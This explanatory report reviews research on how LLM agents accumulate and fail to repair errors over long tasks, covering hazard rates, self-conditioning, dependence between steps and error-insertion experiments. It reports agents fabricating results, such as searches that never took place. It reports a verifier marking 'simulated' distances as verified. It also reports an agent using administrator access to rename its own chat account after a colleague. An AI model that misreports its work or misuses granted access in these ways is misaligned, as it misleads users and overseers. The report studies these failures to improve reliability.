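None of this rules out a real fall in the hazard rate. An agent might be most likely to fail early, when it interprets the instructions and chooses an approach, and have fewer ways to fail after that. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, step-level accuracy fell over long trajectories, which suggests the opposite. Success rates for whole tasks can't settle the question. Controlled tests of individual steps are needed to separate the effects of earlier mistakes from those of harder work.

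Even if the hazard rate falls, a team still needs some checks late in a run. An agent at step 90 may have been working from a fatal mistake since step 10, so a reviewer has to check the existing work before relying on the lower rate. Late actions may also do more harm, for example when an agent publishes its code at the end.

### Human minutes are not agent steps

Ord's and Hamilton's hazard rates are per minute of human time, while the product rule uses an error rate per step. The two would be interchangeable only if every human minute corresponded to the same number of agent steps. METR says agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write code all at once rather than gradually. A task that takes a person ten times as long may therefore not take an agent ten times as many steps.

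This alone could make the hazard rate fall. Suppose an agent has the same error rate at every step of every task, but a task that takes a person ten times as long needs only five times as many steps. The number of steps then grows roughly as *t*^0.7, and the product rule gives the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7, in which the hazard rate per human minute falls as tasks get longer.

METR also leaves out the tasks that best fit the product rule. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could solve them at the same time. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Ord's example of two days' work fits the product rule exactly if the days are unrelated, but METR would then count it as two one-day tasks.

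Nguyen and Fithian scored each task's difficulty for AI by how all 26 models performed on it, and fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to relate difficulty to human time. Difficulty generally rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

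They tested the spline by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on the others. It beat a logistic baseline on all 12 measures, although the advantage for most individual models was too small to be certain. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the spline and logistic curves were nearly the same, so the spline hardly changes their 50% horizons.

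The flat region is hard to explain if the curves describe what happens during a run. Agents would have to become almost incapable of failing after the second minute of human time, and then start failing again after the thirtieth. More likely, METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. This also makes it hard to translate very high success rates into task lengths. In the 40-hour example, two of the three estimates of the 99% horizon fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time is a poor predictor of an agent's success. Someone who needs 99% reliability would do better to test the agent many times on the specific kind of task they need done.

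Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the steady relationship above 30 minutes may not hold beyond roughly 30 hours, where their data end, or for other kinds of work. They cite studies that found only a weak relationship between the time a task takes humans and AI success in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed work that the company's own researchers gave them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

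The three curves in the earlier table give an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks an 89% to 95% chance of completing a three-hour task. If OpenAI's researchers were using agents about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, METR's results suggest that roughly one in ten of their tasks should have failed, but about half did.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. That ratio is less certain than it looks, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capabilities instead of using measured ones. But OpenAI's 46% figure alone implies a 50% horizon of under four hours on its own research tasks.

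Differences in the work probably explain much of the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them against clear criteria. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR (2026) notes that most projects that take people months require collaboration, which its tasks don't include. An agent at OpenAI may also have to work with code and decisions that nobody has fully explained to it.

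Success at OpenAI also depended on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If both kinds of task were equally long, the hazard rate would be about six times as high for the coding tasks as for the monitoring tasks. A team that does both should therefore measure their success rates separately and spend more of its reviewers' time on the inference code, even when those tasks are shorter.

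## Controlled long-execution tests: does one mistake make the next more likely?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task whose steps are all about equally hard to separate the effects of earlier mistakes from those of harder steps. They inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers and measured how well it continued.

### A task with nothing to plan

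The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the correct answers are 12 and then −18. The model needs no planning or outside knowledge, because each word determines the next step and the dictionary contains all the numbers. It can go wrong only in carrying out the steps, which Sinha and colleagues call execution.

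The tests measured accuracy in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If a model wrongly answers 13, then correctly subtracts 30 to get −17, it has made only one mistake. If turn accuracy falls, the model is making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

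Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failed runs, far above the model's error rate on the first turn. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

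### Writing mistakes into the record

Accuracy may have fallen because models perform worse with a longer record, whatever it contains, or because their own earlier mistakes mislead them. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they supplied, made a chosen fraction of those wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

The tests found both effects. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suspect it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

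Larger models make fewer mistakes and so complete more turns, but their mistakes can still lead to others. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no mistakes. Their accuracy still fell as the share of mistakes in the record increased.

Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. In reasoning mode, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reasoning models benefit from training that rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. These models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may approach each turn afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

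Telling a model to check its previous total before continuing worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed after the checking filled their context (the text a model can take in at once). The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking, so a self-check can fail in the same way as the original work when both depend on the same skill.

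### Which findings hold for newer models

The latest models still decline over long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that simulates 3D scenes. On one set of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra, and of Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, fell to about a fifth of their short-task level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's Codex harness. But these results don't show whether earlier mistakes caused the decline, because each stage may also be harder to get right in a simulation with more stages.

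*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) partly repeats the inserted-mistake experiment in a more realistic setting, simulated household chores. In a controlled test on Qwen3-8B, an older, small model, failed actions in the record made agents somewhat less likely to complete the chores. For newer models, the paper reports only an association. GPT-5.1, for example, completed 80.5% of the chores in runs without a failed action and 33.3% in runs with one.

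Another follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), used the same Qwen3 models as the original experiment. The models could keep a written counter that went up by one each turn, but they failed to keep the running sum correct. A harness could therefore make an agent more reliable by giving it simpler updates, even if the number of turns stays the same.

The finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning is the one that most needs replicating, because current agents usually reason before they act. It comes from one family of models adding numbers. An agent debugging a program can't ignore its earlier work the way a model recalculating a total can, because it has to know which fixes it has already tried.

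Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that a pattern resembling it appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistance), 33% on WebShop (a shopping simulation) and 48% on ALFWorld (the household simulation). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

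### Three studies of whole runs

*Beyond pass@1* gives what appears to be the strongest evidence that errors compound faster than the product rule predicts. It covers 10 open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task. Qwen3 30B had a 22% success rate on long tasks, below the 33% the rule predicts if each long task is equivalent to four short ones.

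However, this result is unusual in the study, because the same calculation underestimates the success rate of eight of the ten models. It predicts that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model would complete 30% of long tasks, but the model completed 63%. The factor of four is also doubtful, because the long tasks take people 30 minutes to two hours and the short ones five minutes at most. Some document tasks that take people about an hour needed only four to eight tool calls. The harness also stopped runs that used too much text or repeated the same call three times within six steps, which could affect long tasks more. The study therefore gives little support for positive dependence between steps, although it concludes that errors are positively correlated.

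*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tests nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on four synthetic tasks, such as keeping account balances up to date. Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 to 0.44 during long runs, which may partly reflect earlier errors. Once an agent made an error, its accuracy rarely recovered. A wrong balance can make every later balance wrong, even if the agent does the remaining sums correctly.

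A constant error rate could then produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each of 30 steps, and every answer after its first error is also wrong. On average, 90% of its answers in the first third would be right, compared with 60% in the last third. Turn accuracy in the running-sum experiment avoids this problem because it measures whether each update is correct, not whether the total is.

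A better sign of a rising error rate comes from a task in which agents had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time on chains of 8 links. If each half of a 16-link chain also had an 87% chance of success, the product rule would predict 76% for the whole chain, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. The links are all of the same kind, so harder steps are a less likely explanation. However, the models are old, and some results are odd. For example, Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 links than on 4.

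Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used a better comparison. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and software tasks, 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee focused on the 515 cases in which a model both succeeded and failed at the same task. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in most of the successful runs and counted calls to any other tool as off-path. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, compared with a base rate of 18.1%.

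This calculation compares calls within the same run, so differences in how often tasks need unusual tools don't distort it. But an off-path call isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent using a less common but valid method may need the same tool several times in a row. The increase was 20.7 points in successful runs and 24.7 in failed ones, so most of the clustering occurs even when the run succeeds. The clustering is better evidence that agents persist with an approach than that one mistake makes another more likely.

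### Estimating dependence from agent logs

A team with labelled logs can estimate dependence between an agent's steps with Yang and Park's formula.

In an invented example, an agent looks up a customer's order and then calculates a refund. In 200 runs, it makes an error in the lookup 40 times (*w*), and in 14 of those runs (*m*) it also makes an error in the refund. In the 160 runs with a correct lookup, it gets the refund wrong 16 times, so the team takes *k*, the independent error rate, to be 0.1. To count only new errors, the reviewers should judge the refund by the order the agent actually found, even if it was the wrong order. Then

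*a* = (14 − 40 × 0.1)/(40 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

This is between THERP's moderate level (0.14) and its high level (0.5). It is also close to the value from Lee's figures for off-path calls, using 18.1% as *k*. But with only 40 lookup errors, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.45, even if *k* is exactly right.

Dependence of this size between neighboring steps adds only modestly to the total number of errors. If an agent had a 10% error rate after a correct step and 35% after a wrong one, its overall error rate would level off at 13.3% within a few steps. A steady decline in accuracy like the one in the running-sum experiment requires something that builds up over the run, such as the number of old mistakes still in the record or the length of the record.

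### How hard tasks imitate dependence

The refund example has a serious flaw because some orders are harder to handle than others. Of the 200 runs, 60 might involve complicated orders and 140 simple ones.

| Orders | Runs | Lookup wrong | Refund wrong after a wrong lookup | Refund wrong after a correct lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated | 60 | 28 | 14 of 28 (50%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Simple | 140 | 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 128 |
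| All | 200 | 40 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |

The agent gets half of the refunds wrong for complicated orders and none wrong for simple orders, whether or not the lookup was right. The real dependence is therefore zero. The estimate of 0.28 appears only because most of the wrong lookups involve complicated orders.

A team that took the 0.28 to mean that lookup errors cause refund errors might add a check after the lookup, but correcting the lookup would prevent no refund errors. Sending complicated refunds to a person would work better.

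The same problem affects evidence that earlier errors help. Duan and colleagues found that after agents had recovered from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but the types of error they had already fixed once were also likely to be easy ones.

### Repeated runs of the same task

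One remedy is to run the same agent many times on each task and estimate dependence separately for each task. In the refund example, the estimated dependence would be zero for both kinds of order.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can change a result. The paper studies programs that predict whether an agent's run will fail. These programs are usually scored by the chance that they rank a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

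In the paper's example, an agent solves one coding task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only these success rates scores 0.9 across the 20 runs, because most of the failures come from the harder task. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives all ten runs the same risk. On 80,036 real coding runs, this kind of predictor scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

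Predictors based on the agent's actions did only slightly better within tasks. On the same coding runs, one scored 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. On another set of 67,074 runs, scores stayed at chance for the first twenty turns. If early mistakes usually led to a chain of further mistakes, early behavior should predict the outcome better than this. But the predictors used features such as message length and repeated actions, so they could have missed mistakes that looked plausible.

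If a harness calls for a human reviewer because the first few steps look risky, it will mostly pick out hard tasks, not the particular runs that have gone wrong. Early risk is therefore useful for deciding which tasks to give to people in the first place, but it isn't a good reason to interrupt a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only at a within-task score of about 0.84 to 0.93.

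A few repeats are not enough to estimate dependence, because errors at both steps may be rare. Even overall success rates vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run.

Repeated runs also can't remove every shared cause of errors. In one run, an agent might choose a complicated way to solve a task and then make errors at several steps because of that choice. Those errors would cluster even within a single task, although none of them caused the others.

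### Inserting errors on purpose

Another remedy is to insert an error into some runs and compare the later steps with those of runs without an inserted error. The experimenter decides which runs get the error, so the error can't be a sign that the task was hard.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a simple way to introduce an error. The harness intercepts the agent's first tool call and changes one value before running it, for instance replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. In the first example, the agent gets the result for Manchester and has to notice that it is for the wrong city. To estimate how the introduced error affects the chance of further ones, reviewers would count new errors in the later steps.

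The household experiment by Wang, An and colleagues shows why the comparison runs matter. They paused runs a quarter or halfway through, then resumed copies of each from the same state with the same number of actions left. In some copies, they inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house, along with their error messages. In others, they inserted the same amount of neutral text.

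| Inserted turns | Fall in success, failed actions | Fall in success, neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 to 4.7 points | 0.9 to 2.3 points |
| 2 | 5.7 to 6.0 points | 3.0 to 3.8 points |
| 3 | 8.2 to 8.8 points | 5.6 to 5.9 points |

In matched comparisons, failed actions lowered success rates by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text did. The difference was far larger in ordinary runs, where Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its record contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their messages made up at least 40% of the text. Those high-failure runs often contained many more than three failures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the 33-point gap probably comes from harder tasks and runs that were already going badly.

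Inserting an error can also underestimate dependence. An agent that searches the wrong room because it misread the instruction still believes the misreading at the next step, whereas an inserted search of the wrong room doesn't involve a misreading. In THERP's terms, insertion measures the direct effect of one error on the next but misses indirect dependence from a shared cause. Repeated runs include both kinds of dependence, so a team with enough resources should use the two methods together.

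### Should the harness hide old mistakes?

Removing old mistakes from the record might prevent new ones, but shortening the record has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only the most recent turns kept it accurate for longer. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total and the next word. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, shortening the record made success fall faster as tasks got longer, possibly because it also removed information that the models needed.

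Hiding a mistake can also leave its effects in place. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They left that value in place, changed the record of the run, and let one of these models continue.

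When the record included a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When the record was rewritten as if the model had entered the correct value all along, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. Both edits gave the model the right answer, but the rewritten record also implied that nothing was left to fix. The note also differed from the rewritten entry in position and apparent author, which may explain part of the gap in results.

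A harness should therefore correct the state of the task before it removes a mistake from the agent's record, or leave a clear note about what is still wrong. If it returns to a checkpoint, it should restore the record and the files or database together.

### Rising and falling hazard rates

These experiments suggest that agents can become more likely to err as a run continues, while METR's results suggest that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. Both can be true because METR's curves combine easy and hard tasks.

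The earlier example had 500 easy tasks with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step and 500 hard tasks with a 5% chance. Suppose both rates double after step 50. The agent survives the first 50 steps in 51% of tasks, and it survives the next 50 steps in 84% of those. The average hazard rate falls from about 1.3% per step in the first half to about 0.4% in the second, even though the rate doubled in every task.

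The projections in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* show the same effect of averaging. The study reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step. Under the product rule, that would mean a 2% chance of completing 8 steps, but the study projects 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. These figures make sense only as averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, some of them close to perfect.

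Self-conditioning affects the hazard rate only in tasks where the agent can continue after a mistake. If every mistake were fatal, an agent still running would have no mistakes in its record, and only a longer record or harder steps could raise its hazard rate. In most real tasks, an agent can continue after a failed command or a wrong search, and these errors can make a fatal one more likely. Repairing an early error may therefore also prevent later ones, as long as the repair corrects whatever the agent believed when it made the error.

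## Ninety-five failed agent runs: where errors enter and why they are not repaired

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed agent runs from the error that started each failure to the wrong answer or stalled task at the end. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7.

### Tracing a failure to its source

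The runs come from six multi-agent systems. Most belong to Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that usually require web research. Of these, 29 used Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Another 59 used CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents with different roles. The other seven runs come from a smaller, mixed collection.

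A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude, a language model, read each run in full and looked for the earliest error that contributed to the failure. It then recorded how the error spread, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded, citing a specific step for each. Nobody measured how well Claude's annotations agreed with those of humans using the same instructions.

People had already labeled each Who&When run with the step whose correction would have saved it, and this label is the best available check on Claude's starting point. Claude's starting point matched the label in 40 of 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. Some difference is expected, because the earliest error is often not the easiest to correct. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan usually already contained a wrong assumption, and people had marked a later step where an agent merely acted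 on it.

In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure typically surfaced about two thirds of a run later. Of the 95 errors, 40 were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 25 were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search that never took place, and 10 were observations that an agent misread or dropped. In 71 runs, the error first corrupted what the agents knew about the task, such as a plan or a belief about a web page.

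### Eighty-one turns of waiting

Wang and colleagues also describe a run that was not among the 95, from a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator.

The agent's second browser action opened the user administration page. Seven actions later, it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It guessed an address for the repository and one for the company wiki, then tried two web searches, all without success. It opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and asked "Alex" for the address. For the rest of the run, it reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

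The chat contained two signs of trouble, the duplicate name in the directory and Mike Chen's name above the message, but the agent reacted to neither. A harness could have stopped it after, say, five identical waiting turns, but that would have shown only that the agent was stuck. If the agent had then sent the question again in the same conversation, it would still have been asking the wrong person. To recover, it had to find out whom it had written to and realize that Alex had not received the question.

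### Four conditions for recovery

This run suggests four conditions for recovery. Evidence against the error has to exist, someone has to notice it, someone has to find the cause, and someone has to remove the wrong state. The chance of recovery is then

*r* = P(evidence exists) × P(someone notices it) × P(someone finds the cause) × P(someone removes the wrong state)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If each is 80%, the agent recovers from only 41% of its errors. Perfect noticing would raise that to just 51%.

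| Condition | What Wang and colleagues recorded | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists | Something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure | 68 |
| Someone notices | An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 |
| Someone finds the cause | No separate count | – |
| Someone removes the wrong state | A response removed all of it | 0 |
| | A response removed part of it | 4 |

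The rows are separate counts, so dividing one by another doesn't give the probabilities in the formula. For example, agents responded in 34 runs, more than the 29 in which anything clearly flagged a problem.

In the 27 runs without contradicting evidence, a reviewer who read only the trajectory would have needed outside knowledge to catch the error. A check can sometimes create the missing evidence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to move into a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without any message, and the agent built a website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository. A command that printed the current folder would have exposed the error at step 3.

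Even when evidence exists, agents often don't use it. In 41 of the 68 runs with evidence, an agent had it in view but never mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents are much better at noticing explicit error messages than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into the tools of six models as they worked through 24 tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They reported problems after 26.8% of calls that had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection. An instruction to check every tool result made no measurable difference in the two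 models that received it. Validating values in the harness as they arrive is more promising than instructing the agent to check them.

Finding the cause of a problem is harder than noticing the problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* gave six models the full records of failed runs and asked each to find the first mistake. The highest accuracy in finding the exact step was 27% for software-repair runs and 32% for command-line runs. These models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest, but the agents in most of these studies are even older. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of failed coding runs, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem once the run could no longer be saved. Those runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point.

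This may explain why noticing a mistake helped so little in *Locating Hidden Failures*. On software repairs, agents went on to solve the task after 76% of first mistakes, whether or not they noticed them. On command-line tasks, they did so after 18% of the mistakes they noticed and 16% of those they didn't. The paper attributes the gap between the two kinds of work to feedback from software tests, which expose mistakes and confirm repairs. But the paper counts any run that ends in success as a recovery, so the rate may also be higher on software tasks because more of the mistakes there do no lasting harm.

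### Why a retry can repeat the error

Most of the responses Wang and colleagues found were retries or new plans. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that its agents were stuck in a loop and ordered a new plan. The agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of misunderstanding a task, and a misunderstanding always makes the attempt fail. If it rereads the instructions for each of three attempts, with independent chances of error, misunderstandings make all three fail 0.8% of the time. If it reuses its first interpretation, they make all three fail 20% of the time, and more retries don't help. THERP calls this complete dependence between the attempts.

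In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to break this dependence. They gave an agent doing simulated household tasks an observation that was two actions out of date. Four actions later, they ran copies from the same state with and without a recovery step. Asking the agent to plan again raised its success rate by 1.5 percentage points, while making it look at its surroundings again raised the rate by 13.4 points.

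An extra look raised success by 10.4 points even when its result was hidden from the agent, so most of the benefit didn't depend on reading the new information. The extra action may have pushed the agent out of a repetitive pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It covered 67 tasks and one 14-billion-parameter model, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### What a checkpoint can restore

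According to Wang and colleagues' annotations, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have followed the same faulty instructions again. In the other four, the error had spread to shared information that a local restore doesn't reach. Restoring the agents also doesn't undo outside effects, such as the renamed chat account.

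Even the figure of 35 depends on someone having already detected the error, and the annotator credited checkpoints with both revealing the error and reaching it in only one run. Since failures usually surfaced long after the error, a harness should keep several older checkpoints as well as the latest. It should also give the restored agent a description of what went wrong, because the same model may repeat its choice given the same information.

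### What a collection of failures leaves out

The study's design almost guarantees the finding that no response fully removed the wrong state. Every run failed, and the annotator looked for an error whose consequences reached the failure, which ruled out any error the agents had completely repaired. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human label, the labeled step was a real error, but the agents had repaired it before a different error made the task fail. These systems can repair errors, but a sample of failed runs can't show how often they do.

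Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including 610 successful coding runs alongside 1,184 failed ones. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run independently. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, and the median successful recovery took five steps. Visible error signals were about equally common in both groups, but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap may come from the method, which stops counting a failed run's responses once the run can no longer be saved.

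In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model provider blocked one of the orchestrator's calls, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have repaired their errors if the run had continued. Who&When mostly attributes these failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web browser, so an engineer using its labels would look in the wrong part of the system.

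Wang and colleagues also judged which controls might have helped with each error. They counted 70 runs for an independent judge that read the unused evidence, 64 for a fixed statement of the task's requirements and limits, and 31 for human review. These counts do not estimate how many failures each control would prevent, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, and a judge might overlook the same evidence the agents did.

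*Locating Hidden Failures* does test an intervention, in which Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes, chooses the best of several finished attempts at each task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a command-line benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software-repair benchmark. The result shows that spotting bad runs is useful, but the method discards them instead of repairing them. It therefore needs several complete attempts at the same task, which is impractical if each attempt sends emails or spends money.

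### Inserting errors to measure recovery

A team can also get a recovery factor by inserting errors, as in the tests of dependence, then letting every run finish and counting the successes. The table gives an invented example with pairs of runs that start from the same saved state.

| | No inserted error | Inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Successful runs | 160 (80%) | 96 (48%) |

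Dividing 48% by 80% gives 60%, the share of inserted errors that didn't ruin the task. This assumes that a run succeeds as often after a repair as it would have without the error. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 51% to 70%.

However, the agent may not have repaired all of those errors. Suppose reviewers find that it removed the wrong value in 90 runs, and that the value remained but made no difference in 30 others. The agent then repaired 45% of the errors, and another 15% were harmless. The team would use the combined 60% for *r* in the simple formula for task success, because harmless errors don't ruin the task either. It would use 45% to judge how well the agent repairs errors.

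In the same experiment, reviewers can record the four conditions separately: whether evidence of the inserted error appeared, whether the agent noticed that evidence, whether it identified the error, and whether it removed every copy. They should also vary the type of error, because an agent that handles a timeout well may never question a false statement in its plan.

In Kraishan's tests, two runs of the same model on the same task reached the same final state 63.3% of the time when no fault was inserted. Runs matched a fault-free run 39.9% of the time after a tool disappeared and 60.4% of the time after a tool returned a wrong value. Dividing these rates by 63.3% gives apparent recovery factors of 63% and 95%. But an agent can repeat a wrong value to the user and still leave every file and database correct, so the 95% is not evidence that agents repair wrong values. A better test would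 also score what the agent tells the user.

Recovery steps can also do harm, which a single recovery factor hides. In Xiao and colleagues' main set of 106 tasks, looking again after an outdated observation saved 17 runs that would have failed but caused 10 others to fail. When the observation had been correct, looking again saved 2 runs and caused 6 to fail. On these figures, making the agent look again in every run would raise the success rate only if more than 36% of runs had an outdated observation. That threshold is very uncertain, since a second set of 100 tasks showed no net harm when the observation was correct.

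### Are the early steps riskier?

Zhao and colleagues also found that the decisive error came early, at a median of step 7 in failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. The typical run became unrecoverable around step 12 and first showed a visible sign of trouble around step 16. "Unrecoverable" here means only that no correct recovery followed, so a better agent might have saved some of these runs. In 39% of failed runs, the agent had no step in which to recover after the decisive error.

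*Locating Hidden Failures* found that errors came later. The median first mistake came at step 7 in failed command-line runs, which had a median of 24 steps, and at step 14 in failed software repairs, which had a median of 23. The paper counts only decisions that change the course of the task, so it may date some errors later than Wang and colleagues do, since they also count a false assumption in a plan.

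An early first error also doesn't mean that early steps are more dangerous, because the first of several fatal errors tends to come early even when every step is equally risky. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of a fatal error at each of 60 steps and keeps working after it makes one. About 95% of its runs fail, and in half of those the first fatal error occurs by step 13, or 22% of the way through, which is close to Wang and colleagues' 18%.

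Removing the earliest error may therefore not prevent the failure. In 34 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error that also led to the failure. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, about 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake. Early review is still worthwhile because it leaves less work to redo, but it can't replace later checks.

The types of error may also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. Across more than 3,100 runs, planning and memory failures became dominant as the tasks got longer. A language model labelled the causes of failure, and its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 40 runs.

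By contrast, *Locating Hidden Failures* classifies only 1.2% of mistakes as memory failures. The difference may partly be due to labeling, because that paper counts ignoring an instruction as a planning failure, while *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* counts forgetting one as a memory failure. It is often hard to tell from a trajectory whether an agent forgot a requirement or disregarded it. A harness can guard against both by keeping the requirements outside the agent's working notes and checking the result against them near the end.

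### Reviewing briefs and plans

In 13 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, the error entered before the agents began the work. Most of these were CaptainAgent runs in which the manager garbled the task or replaced it with a different one, so its team never saw the real question. A person or program could catch such errors by comparing the manager's instructions with the user's original request. This takes little effort because both texts are short and the reviewer doesn't need to follow the agents' work.

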